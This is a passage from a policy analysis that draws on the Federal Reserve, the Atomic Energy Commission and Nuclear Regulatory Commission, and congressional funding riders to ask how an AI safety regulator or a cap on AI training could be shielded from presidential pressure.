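On September 4, Trump threatened that unless the Federal Reserve lowered rates, he would stop trade with countries that sell more to the United States than they buy from it (Talking Points Memo, *Trump's Threats to Stop Trade Couldn't Keep the Fed from Hiking*). Twelve days later, the committee voted 12–0 to raise rates by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75% and 4% (Federal Reserve, 2026). Trump called it "a raise against Trump" but blamed a "very hostile" board rather than Warsh (Pringle, 2026, *It's a raise against Trump*).

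The vote is good evidence that appointing the chair does not give a President control over interest rates. Warsh led a rate rise seven weeks before congressional elections, against the wishes of the President who had chosen him. But it tested the Fed's independence less than a close decision would have. Inflation had been above the Fed's target for more than five years, and most investors expected the rise.

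Pressure that outsiders cannot see is harder to assess. Trump said Warsh called him on December 3 to praise the economy, a few days before a meeting at which investors expected another rate rise. Earlier calls that Trump disclosed do not appear in the Federal Reserve's published calendars, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him to praise strong* (2026), whereas Powell had disclosed several meetings with Trump and described what they discussed. Congress could require an AI commission to publish every contact with the White House within days, although an official might still hide a call.

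### The committee of inquiry

The Supreme Court noted in June that Trump could try again to remove Cook if he followed the proper procedure. In October, Trump set up a three-member committee to decide whether there was cause. Its members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, and two other officials Trump appointed. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reported that the committee would question Cook for up to four hours in a closed hearing on November 5.

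Cook's lawyers at first said she might attend. In November they refused, calling the process unfair and its outcome predetermined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*. The White House had warned that the committee might hold her absence against her. EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reported that the White House moved the hearing to December 14 and that Cook would consider attending if it changed the panel and gave her time to study the evidence. By December 4 the committee had not held the hearing or made a recommendation.

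Even a successful removal might not give Trump a majority, because his three appointees would hold only half of the six remaining seats. The Republican Senate would have less than three weeks after the hearing to confirm a replacement, and the Democrats who take over in January could refuse to confirm anyone. Nick Timiraos, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (2026), thinks the Democrats' victory may be the strongest check yet on Trump's efforts. He calls the earlier checks (Tillis's refusal, Powell's decision to stay and the court rulings) "piecemeal."

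A foreign government reading the statutes in 2024 could have predicted that Cook would sue, but hardly what Tillis and Powell would do. The long terms helped by giving Powell a seat he could keep, but he also had to want to stay.

### Proposals to copy the model

Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, suggested in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) that Congress might hand other technical subjects, such as the details of tax policy, to independent experts. *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of the AI lab DeepMind, made a prominent proposal for an international Geotechnology Stability Board. Its model is the Financial Stability Board, through which central banks and finance ministries watch for threats to the world economy. Such a board could warn about dangerous systems, but it would not stop an American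 president from abandoning a cap on AI.

Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023, which also covered AI, followed the older model of a five-member regulatory commission. After *Slaughter*, a President could dismiss the commission's members at will.

### What an AI body could copy

The Federal Reserve's independent funding would be its easiest feature to copy. Congress could let an AI body keep the fees it charges labs for licenses, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that Congress may fund an agency outside the annual budget. But such funding did little to protect the agency in that case, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, under hostile leadership. In February 2025 its acting director, who was also Trump's budget director, declined to draw its next payment. That July Republicans used budget reconciliation to cut the maximum it could draw by almost half. Fees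 would also make an AI body depend on a handful of labs, a weakness the Federal Reserve avoids because it creates its own money.

Congress could also write staggered 14-year terms into an AI law, but they would do little if the President could fire members early. Giving votes to people the President does not appoint, as the law does for the Federal Reserve's regional bank presidents, would go further but be legally risky. The Constitution generally requires officials with significant federal power to be appointed by the President, a court or a department head. Senators challenged the bank presidents' votes on this ground, and an appeals court declined to decide the question in 1981 and 1987. A new AI body would lack the century of practice that the Federal Reserve can cite in its defense.

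The Federal Reserve's measurable target is much harder to reproduce. Even inflation has several measures. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh put inflation at about 3.6%, 3.2% or 2.4%, depending on the index and whether it included food and energy. But all three figures were above 2%, so people who disagreed about interest rates could agree that prices were rising too fast. AI risk has no comparable index. Regulators can count the operations in a training run, but a large run may be harmless and a small one dangerous. They can also test a model's abilities, but there is no agreed way to turn the results into a probability of disaster.

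An AI body could use computing power as a stand-in for risk and explain to specialists any divergence between the two, as Germany's central bank did with its money-supply targets. A rival might prefer this because a limit on computing power is easier to check than a judgment about risk. But the body would then give up much of the freedom to choose methods that makes the Federal Reserve flexible.

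An AI commission would also get slower feedback than the Federal Reserve does. Changes in interest rates can take a year or more to affect prices, but bond markets and surveys show much sooner whether people still believe in the inflation target. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record that near-term inflation expectations rose before the September meeting, mainly because of oil, while longer-term expectations stayed close to 2%. If a President pressed an AI commission to accept weaker safety tests, years might pass without an accident, and neither he nor his critics could prove whether the tests had mattered.

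The Federal Reserve also benefits from agreement among economists. They argue about when to raise rates, but most accept that high inflation is harmful and that politicians are tempted to cause it. Former chairs appointed by Presidents of both parties publicly condemned the inquiry into Powell. AI researchers disagree about much more basic questions, such as whether AI could threaten humanity's survival. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn that it could, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, dismisses the fear. A President who wanted to overrule an AI commission could easily find a distinguished scientist to support him.

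Financial markets would probably make an AI cap harder to keep. A President who attacks the Federal Reserve alarms the government's lenders, whereas lifting an AI cap would more likely raise the share prices of chipmakers and AI companies. Congress could create some pressure in the other direction by requiring labs to insure against large accidents, since insurers would then lose money if a President weakened the safety rules. But insurers would have few past accidents on which to base their prices, and might refuse to cover the worst risks.

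### The accountability objection

Before he joined the Federal Reserve, Miran co-wrote a paper that called the Fed's independence an outdated "shibboleth" and proposed shorter terms to give Presidents more influence. At his 2025 confirmation hearing, he defended the paper by saying that democratic oversight was important (Mena, 2025, *Trump's Fed pick grilled over his ability to distance himself*). Voters can remove a President who mishandles the economy, but not a Fed governor. Independent officials also make serious mistakes. The Fed did not begin raising rates until March 2022, when inflation was already close to 8%.

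The objection is stronger for AI. A commission that licensed large models would decide which companies could grow, which medical or military uses had to wait, and how much danger the public should accept for faster progress. Those choices depend on values as well as expertise.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that elected legislators can legitimately bind themselves by delegating to an independent agency, provided they choose the goal, can monitor the results and remain free to change the law. He would allow this only where society's preferences are reasonably settled, politicians have trouble keeping their promises, and experts know which tools work. He also argues that the agency should not make major choices about values or about who gains and loses.

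AI policy clearly meets Tucker's condition about promises but meets his other conditions poorly. By his reasoning, Congress should set the cap and specify which test results would justify changing it, and an independent body should only run the tests and apply the rule. That body would have much less discretion than the Federal Reserve and would be easier to defend to voters, but Congress would have to revise the law whenever the tests stopped measuring the danger.

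## The record of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Congress has written a detailed law for a dangerous new technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear energy under the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and Congress loosened the Act's secrecy rules over the next 12 years. In 1974 Congress created a separate safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and no President fired one of its members until 2025.

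### A civilian commission and a powerful committee

In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy and imposed long prison terms for leaks. Many scientists who had built the bomb lobbied against the bill. Senator Brien McMahon proposed civilian control instead, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada alarmed Congress in early 1946, and he had to accept stricter secrecy and a formal advisory role for the military.

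The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five civilian members whom the President could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission owned the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can power a reactor or a bomb. Companies could work for it as contractors but could not use atomic energy commercially. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official NRC history, describes the result as a virtual government monopoly. These limits were much stricter than a cap on private AI training runs would be.

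The act also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house. Joint committees usually only study a subject, but this one handled every atomic energy bill and could send bills to both houses. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed." Secrecy also strengthened the committee, because few other members of Congress knew enough to challenge it.

The AEC had little independence over weapons, because the act left decisions about producing them to the President. In late 1949 its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a rush to build a hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. McMahon, who by then chaired the Joint Committee, pressed Harry Truman to go ahead, and in January 1950 Truman overruled the commission's majority and did so. Almost the whole argument took place in secret. The commission's opposition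 was perhaps the closest an insulated American agency has come to restraining a strategic technology.

### The ban on sharing with Britain

British scientists had helped build the bomb. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec in 1943 to pool their countries' work, and in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both governments agreed to end it. These were secret executive agreements, and hardly anyone in Congress knew about them.

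The 1946 act barred the AEC from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any country until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. The restriction would last as long as Congress did nothing. Congress could use similar approval rules for an AI cap. The act's secrecy rules also blocked the sharing of weapons data. McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that he would have written the law differently if he had known about the Quebec agreement.

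Britain decided in 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. By then the Soviet Union had tested one too, so it already knew much of what the ban kept from Britain. American officials discussed closer cooperation with Britain in 1949, but British police then arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime British team who had spied for the Soviet Union. His arrest gave supporters of the ban a good argument, and the talks collapsed.

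Congress loosened the ban slightly in 1951. In 1954 it allowed civilian cooperation and let allies learn the size, weight and effects of American weapons for defense planning. In 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress let the President share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" of their own, which in practice meant Britain.

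The ban held for 12 years under two Presidents who wanted more cooperation than it allowed, which is strong evidence that a statute can bind the executive branch. But the ban also broke an American promise. If a President gave Beijing secret assurances as part of an AI deal, Congress could unknowingly pass a law that contradicted them.

### One agency for promotion and safety

By 1954 officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead in civilian nuclear power. A new Atomic Energy Act let private companies build reactors and required the AEC both to encourage them and to protect the public from radiation. The agency also continued to make nuclear weapons. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would stop the new industry before it got started.

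The conflict between these duties appeared almost at once. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that they lacked the information to be sure it could run there safely. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

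The AEC had refused to give Michigan's governor the experts' report, and it offered the Joint Committee a copy only if members kept it confidential. The committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, responded in 1957 with a law that made the expert panel permanent, required its reports on reactor applications to be made public and required public hearings. He attached these reforms to a bill the AEC badly wanted, which gave reactor owners government-backed accident insurance.

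Anderson's committee was a poor overseer of safety in other ways, because it also wanted reactors built quickly. In 1956 its Democratic members had tried to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself, and by 1971 the committee was pressing the agency to license plants faster. The AEC was struggling to keep up, because its licensing and inspection work had grown by about 600% between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff had grown by about 50%.

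In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC researchers simulated a reactor losing its cooling water through a break. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. Their model was only nine inches long and differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove that the safety systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public, and at first even from the Joint Committee, while it drafted new requirements. When the result became public, critics demanded a halt to licensing, and the AEC held hearings that produced more than 22,000 pages of testimony.

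Congress split the AEC in 1974. The NRC took over licensing and safety, and another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development. Critics had objected to one agency both developing and regulating nuclear power, but Richard Nixon wanted a new agency because he hoped it would license plants faster during the energy crisis. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

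### Three Mile Island

The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission also soon missed a serious danger. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread what was happening and cut the emergency water to a trickle. About half the core melted. The building around the reactor held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million curies inside the reactor. Later studies found no increase in cancer nearby attributable to the accident.

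Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC had concentrated on the risk that a large pipe would break. The accident began instead with a minor malfunction that operators made worse. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. After the accident, the NRC tightened operator training, created an office to study operating data and stationed at least two inspectors at every site. Congress had given the NRC a clearer purpose by separating safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, but the agency still had to learn which failures to look for. An AI regulator would probably face the same difficulty, and would need reports of small incidents from every lab.

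### Too lenient, or too cautious

Critics have accused the NRC both of protecting the industry and of strangling it, and there is evidence for each charge.

For years, the operator of the Millstone plant in Connecticut broke a rule on moving used fuel with the NRC's knowledge. The NRC fined the company $100,000 over the harassment of employees who had raised safety concerns. An internal task force later judged that the fuel practice posed little danger. But investigations found hundreds of other deficiencies, and in 1996 the NRC's inspector general faulted the agency for acting too late.

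The case of Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant, is more worrying. In late 2001 the NRC let the plant's owner postpone an inspection for cracks by several weeks. When workers did inspect, they found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to spare the company money.

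The opposite charge is that the NRC's caution stopped new reactors. A 1994 report by the consulting firm Towers Perrin, written for the industry's main lobby, accused the agency of pricing nuclear power out of the market. Walker and Wellock compare two New England plants. Yankee Rowe got its operating license in 1960, four years after applying for a construction permit, and cost about $39 million. Seabrook took 17 years, from 1973 to 1990, and cost over $6 billion. Per unit of capacity, Seabrook cost about 23 times as much, or roughly five times as much after adjusting for general inflation.

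Regulation explains only part of this decline. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. The NRC still granted full-power licenses to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980. It licensed 14 new large reactors between 2012 and 2018, but companies have finished only two, both in Georgia, years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. Utilities in South Carolina abandoned two others after spending about $9 billion.

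The NRC was nonetheless slower than it needed to be. It took about six years to fully approve NuScale's first small reactor design. Its staff later finished reviewing TerraPower's construction permit application in 18 months instead of the planned 27, according to POWER (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which campaigns for advanced reactors, attributes such faster reviews to better project management under the existing rules.

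The two criticisms are compatible, because a regulator can demand years of paperwork from a newcomer and still hesitate to shut down an operating plant that earns money every day. An AI regulator could likewise come to be strict with new labs and lenient with established ones.

### How the NRC lost its insulation

Before Donald Trump returned to office, Congress had begun to change the NRC's priorities, restoring some of the duty to promote nuclear power that it had separated from safety regulation half a century earlier. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the Senate 88–2, required the agency to work more efficiently and to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In January 2025 the commission adopted a statement that it protects the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear energy. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee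 that oversees the NRC, later said the change reflected a need to "rapidly expand nuclear capacity," according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*.

Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. It directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on new reactors within 18 months and license renewals within 12. The order enforces these deadlines by limiting the fees the agency may collect from applicants. Three weeks later Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without accusing him of neglect or misconduct. Hanson had spoken publicly about the agency's independence and was the first NRC commissioner any President had fired, according to ProPublica.

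At a meeting in Idaho, a government lawyer told those present to assume that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do," according to records that ProPublica reviewed. He later became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy. Commissioner Annie Caputo resigned in July 2025 to spend more time with her family, Axios (2025) reported. More than 500 of the agency's roughly 2,800 employees left that year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. By January 2026, Trump had filled the empty seats on the commission and named a new chairman, Ho Nieh.

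In February 2026 Nieh announced a reorganization that puts licensing and inspection staff in the same divisions, one each for new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. He said the change would speed up decisions and make them more consistent. It could also make inspectors more reluctant to criticize a plant that their own division had just approved.

The sharpest change was to inspections. Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency*, published by CNN, reported an internal proposal to reduce annual inspection hours by 40%, with cuts of 56% for emergency preparedness, 48% for security and 30% for reactor safety. The commission adopted a version of the plan on March 25. Together with earlier savings and planned security changes, it reduces routine hours by 38%, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight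 Process*. The following week, the commissioners agreed that by 2028 the NRC would stop leading mock terrorist attacks on plants, and its staff would instead watch drills run by plant owners (American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026)). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objected that Congress had mandated the program after the September 11 attacks.

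The NRC's case for fewer inspections is reasonable. Plants have performed better since the current system began in 2000, the inspectors stationed at each site will stay, and officials say that many of the other visits found little. Critics can answer that owners may have been careful because they expected those visits. Matthew Marzano, a commissioner appointed by Joe Biden, voted for the cut and cited both the ADVANCE Act and Trump's order (Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*). Outsiders cannot tell whether he thought the cut was right or gave way early, like the official in Lohmann's model, because he had seen a colleague lose his job.

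*Trump v. Slaughter* came a year after Hanson's dismissal, so it mainly removed any hope that the old protection would return. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that nuclear accidents have become more likely unless companies, insurers and Congress take more responsibility. Serious accidents are too rare to test this prediction soon. The essay also notes that the NRC must still find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" before it licenses a reactor, and that courts now decide for themselves what such words mean. But a court would probably hear a challenge only after the agency had granted the license.

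Procedural requirements have slowed Trump more than the commissioners' legal protection has. The NRC could cut inspections with a vote ten months after his order because no regulation fixed the number of inspection hours, but changing the licensing rules required public notice and comment. The agency finished the first major reactor rule under the order only in October 2026. Its main rewrite, a 553-page proposal from July, was due to reach the commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

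### The commission's defense

Nieh denies that the NRC has lost its autonomy. He told House members in April 2026 that the agency was not under attack from the administration (Portuondo (2026), in *‘Not under attack’*). In June he acknowledged that the agency agreed with the White House on faster licensing but said that this did not compromise safety. He said that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

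Nieh's phrase closely follows the NRC's 1991 principles of good regulation. Under them, independence does not imply isolation, because the agency should openly seek facts and opinions from companies and the public. Nieh applied the idea to "the needs and interests of the country," which is a much broader reason to listen to a President.

A stronger version of his defense is that elected officials should decide how much the country needs nuclear power, and both Congress and the President have asked for more of it. Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, in the Breakthrough Journal, makes the related point that the NRC was never wholly independent, since Congress has always controlled its budget and powers and the President has always chosen its chairman. But these arguments are better reasons for faster decisions than for firing a commissioner who defended the agency's independence.

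The loss of experienced staff is also hard to reconcile with Nieh's assurances. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. He said the agency was meeting its deadlines while reviewing roughly one application at a time, but warned that it might struggle when several arrived together (EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*).

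### Designing a regulator for AI

Congress would need to separate AI safety from promotion more thoroughly than it did for nuclear power. The Energy Department, which promotes reactors, now also authorizes test reactors under its own pilot program. Under the October rule, companies can reuse data from those projects when they apply to the NRC for commercial licenses. The NRC says it will still review every application independently (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). An AI law could prevent a similar arrangement by forbidding any department except the AI safety regulator to approve a training run above the cap. It should also not assign that regulator's role to the Commerce Department, which runs a program to promote American AI abroad.

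An AI regulator would have to keep some test results secret, because they could help others misuse a model or steal it. The AEC's experience suggests that an agency will also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Congress could require the regulator to publish its outside experts' conclusions with the dangerous details removed. It could also require the regulator to give the full reports to several committees, because the Joint Committee was too committed to nuclear power to be the only outside check on the AEC.

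Long terms and protection from dismissal would not insulate commissioners from Congress or the industry. Companies pay most of the NRC's budget through fees, and legislators of both parties wanted faster licensing. The NRC gave the Davis-Besse nuclear plant extra time when the agency had full protection from the President. AI labs could gain similar influence through their fees, data and former employees.

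Congress could reduce these pressures by writing minimum duties into law, such as a set number of inspections for each lab. The expert panel that Anderson made permanent in 1957 shows how much this can achieve. Trump's order told the NRC to shrink the panel to the minimum the law requires. In November 2026 the agency published a rule that ends the panel's routine reviews of license renewals and safety research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The panel will still exist and review new reactors, because only Congress can remove those requirements.

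## The record of research moratoria and funding bans

Congress can also restrain a technology by refusing to pay for it. It usually does this with a funding rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids spending on a named purpose, usually for one year at a time. Riders and similar clauses have limited nuclear tests, anti-satellite weapons, embryo research, gun research and scientific work with China.

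### How a funding rider works

The Constitution lets officials spend only money that Congress has appropriated. A typical rider begins "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to" and then names an activity. An official who knowingly spends the money anyway can face criminal charges, though prosecutors almost never bring them.

A rider normally lasts one year, expiring at the end of September with the money it covers. That makes it formally weaker than an ordinary statute, because its opponents can leave it out of the next spending bill instead of passing a repeal.

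In practice many riders last for decades. Congressional staff usually start from the previous year's text, so a member who wants to drop a rider has to argue for removing it. The rider's supporters can threaten to block the whole bill, which takes only 41 senators. The President can't veto a single clause, and if Congress misses its deadline, the stopgap law that keeps agencies open usually extends the old conditions too. Congress has renewed the Hyde Amendment, which bars most federal payment for abortions, every year since 1976. Joe Biden left it out of his budget proposals, but Congress still included it in the spending laws it passed in 2021 and 2022, when Democrats controlled both houses.

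Congress can also make a clause in a spending law permanent by using a word such as "hereafter." It did so for nuclear tests.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1992

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon on September 23, 1992. By then the House had voted to ban tests for a year unless a former Soviet republic carried one out. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* strongly objected that the ban would delay safety improvements. In a Senate debate that August, Republican Mark Hatfield proposed a longer plan that would end underground testing for good in 1996. It had wide support, since 52 senators had already co-sponsored a test ban by July, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

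Section 507 of Congress's *Public Law 102-377* (1992) followed Hatfield's plan but added a way out:

1. The United States could not test before July 1, 1993.
2. It could then carry out up to 15 tests by the end of September 1996, and no more than five in any reporting period. Most had to involve warheads with new safety features. The President had to send Congress a plan each year and wait 90 days, during which Congress could pass a joint resolution of disapproval.
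3. After September 30, 1996, it could not test underground "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date."

In his signing statement, published in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, President George H. W. Bush objected to the section. But he signed the law, which also paid for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state.

Bill Clinton used none of the 15 permitted tests. He continued the pause even after China tested in October 1993, and in 1996 he signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, which the Senate rejected in 1999. The legal ban on underground tests had already ended in May 1998, when tests by India and Pakistan met its release condition. It had bound the government for about 20 months.

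The United States has nevertheless not tested a nuclear weapon in the 28 years since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), it had already carried out 1,054 tests, and its laboratories now check warheads with computer models and with experiments that produce no nuclear yield. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argues that new American tests would mainly help Russia and China, because both countries would then test too and could catch up. The 1992 law mattered most at the start, when it stopped a President who wanted to keep testing and gave the laboratories a reason to develop alternatives. Since 1998 the restraint has lasted because successive Presidents thought it was in the country's interest.

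### Nuclear testing policy since October 2025

On October 29, 2025, Donald Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Officials have interpreted this in different ways. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said within days that the tests would not be nuclear explosions (ExchangeMonitor, *Trump*, 2025). In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States was ready to match low-yield tests it accused China and Russia of hiding (Tandon, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, 2026). In March, Yeaw's superior, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the administration had not decided what a testing program would look like (Republic World, 2026).

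The government had announced no explosive nuclear test by early December 2026. On September 30 it set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada, but NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains the warheads, described this as an experiment to improve detection of small nuclear tests elsewhere. In November a senior Russian diplomat urged nuclear powers to keep their moratoria and warned that Russia would respond in proportion to an American test (Comănescu 2026, in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*).

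American law would do little to stop a nuclear test. In December 2025 Congress moved the 1992 clause to another part of the U.S. Code without changing its wording or its 1996 date. The condition for lifting the ban had been met since 1998, although the Washington Times (2025) reported that the bill would end the ban because North Korea had tested six times since 2006. The practical obstacles are greater. The Congressional Research Service estimates that preparing a test would take two to three years, mostly because of safety and environmental rules, which the President could waive in an emergency.

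*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed by Nevada Democrat Horsford, would close the gap. Before a test, the President would have to give 180 days' notice and then obtain a joint resolution of approval supported by two-thirds of the Senate. The approval requirement would be a real barrier, but the two-thirds rule would be less reliable because a later Congress could authorize a test by ordinary law, just as Congress ignored a similar rule when it abolished the Medicare payment board.

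### Anti-satellite tests and low-yield warheads

The Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon until 1982, and the next year it promised not to test again as long as others refrained. In September 1985 the US Air Force destroyed an American research satellite with a missile fired from a fighter jet. Three months later Congress banned further tests against objects in space through a rider, unless the President certified that the Soviet Union had resumed testing.

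Moscow did not resume testing, and Congress renewed the ban. In 1986 the Air Force complied with the ban's wording by aiming two missiles at the infrared light of stars, which tested the sensor but could not show that the weapon would hit a satellite. The Air Force canceled the program in 1988, when costs had also risen steeply. The ban lapsed soon afterward, having held throughout its roughly three years. Both sides could track satellites and debris, so neither could easily have hidden a test.

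In 1993 Congress banned research and development that "could lead to" a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. Supporters feared that a President might find small weapons easier to use. The ban, part of a defense law, had no expiration date and did not depend on what any rival did. Officials under George W. Bush complained that scientists were avoiding legitimate studies because nobody could tell in advance what research might lead to.

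Congress repealed the ban in November 2003, but engineering work on such a weapon still needed its specific authorization (U.S. Code note). In 2018 Congress replaced that requirement with a much weaker one, that the Secretary of Energy specifically request the money (U.S. Code). The Navy had a new low-yield warhead at sea by early 2020. In November 2026 two Democratic senators asked the Pentagon about plans for more such weapons, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*.

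The low-yield ban had no expiration date but lasted only ten years, while the formally weaker Hyde Amendment has lasted fifty. One reason is that Congress passes a defense bill every year, and opponents of any limit on weapons can try to attach a repeal to it. An AI cap in a defense bill would be open to repeal in the same way.

### Embryo research

Since January 1996 a rider has barred the health department from funding research "in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed." In 1998 James Thomson, at the University of Wisconsin, obtained the first human embryonic stem cells. Obtaining them destroys the embryo, so he used private money and a separate laboratory.

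Harriet Rabb, the top lawyer at the Department of Health and Human Services, concluded in January 1999 that embryonic stem cells were not themselves embryos. Federal money could therefore pay for research on the cells if someone else had paid to obtain them. George W. Bush limited this funding in 2001 to cell lines that already existed, and Barack Obama removed that limit in 2009.

Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells then sued, arguing that obtaining embryonic stem cells and studying them were parts of the same research. A judge agreed in August 2010 and briefly stopped the funding. In *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2011), an appeals court ruled two to one for the government. It found "research" ambiguous and noted that "are destroyed" is in the present tense, so the rider need not cover embryos destroyed earlier. Congress had also renewed the rider every year knowing how officials read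 it.

The ruling relied on *Chevron*, but it probably survives *Loper Bright*, which left earlier decisions in place. For about 25 years, the effect of the same few words has depended mostly on who was President.

### Gun research

By contrast, officials treated the 1996 gun rider as much broader than its text. The rider barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control," but it didn't mention research. Congress also cut $2.6 million from the agency's budget, exactly what the CDC had spent on gun research the year before. The CDC then stopped nearly all of this research to protect the rest of its funds.

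Congress extended the rider to the National Institutes of Health in 2011. In 2018 Congress stated that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, and at the end of 2019 it provided $25 million for research. The rider's text stayed the same throughout. Jay Dickey, the congressman who wrote it, had publicly regretted its effect by 2012.

In *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death* (2017), David Stark and Nigam Shah calculated that federal funding for gun violence research from 2004 to 2015 was 1.6% of what one would expect from the number of deaths and the spending on other causes of death. The comparison can't isolate the rider's effect, since a subject this divisive might have received little money anyway. Whatever the cause, private foundations did not make up the difference.

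### Edited embryos

A rider from December 2015 is unusual because it affects private companies. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on patients must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may normally begin after 30 days if the agency does not object. The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge an application for a trial that would create or alter an embryo with heritable genetic changes, and provides that any such application "shall be deemed" not to have been received. Without that second provision, the rider might have let trials begin by default, because the FDA would have been unable to respond.

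The rider does not restrict privately funded laboratory work, and scientists in Oregon edited embryos in 2017 without starting a pregnancy. It does block mitochondrial replacement, which Britain permits for preventing some inherited diseases. A New York doctor who offered the procedure carried out part of it in Mexico. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out of its draft bill, but the full committee restored it within weeks. A Chinese scientist had recently announced the birth of gene-edited twins, and few members wanted to appear to allow the same thing.

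### NASA and China

Since 2011 a rider has barred NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China unless Congress specifically authorizes it. Later versions also allow an activity if the agency certifies in advance that it poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. Frank Wolf, the Republican who wrote the rider, chaired the subcommittee that controlled NASA's budget.

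The science office met Chinese officials in May 2011 anyway. The Justice Department defended the office in a legal opinion, arguing that Congress could not use its control of funding to dictate whom the President sends to conduct diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office disagreed and found that the science office had illegally spent about $3,500. No court settled the dispute, but Congress cut the science office's budget by about a third for the next year.

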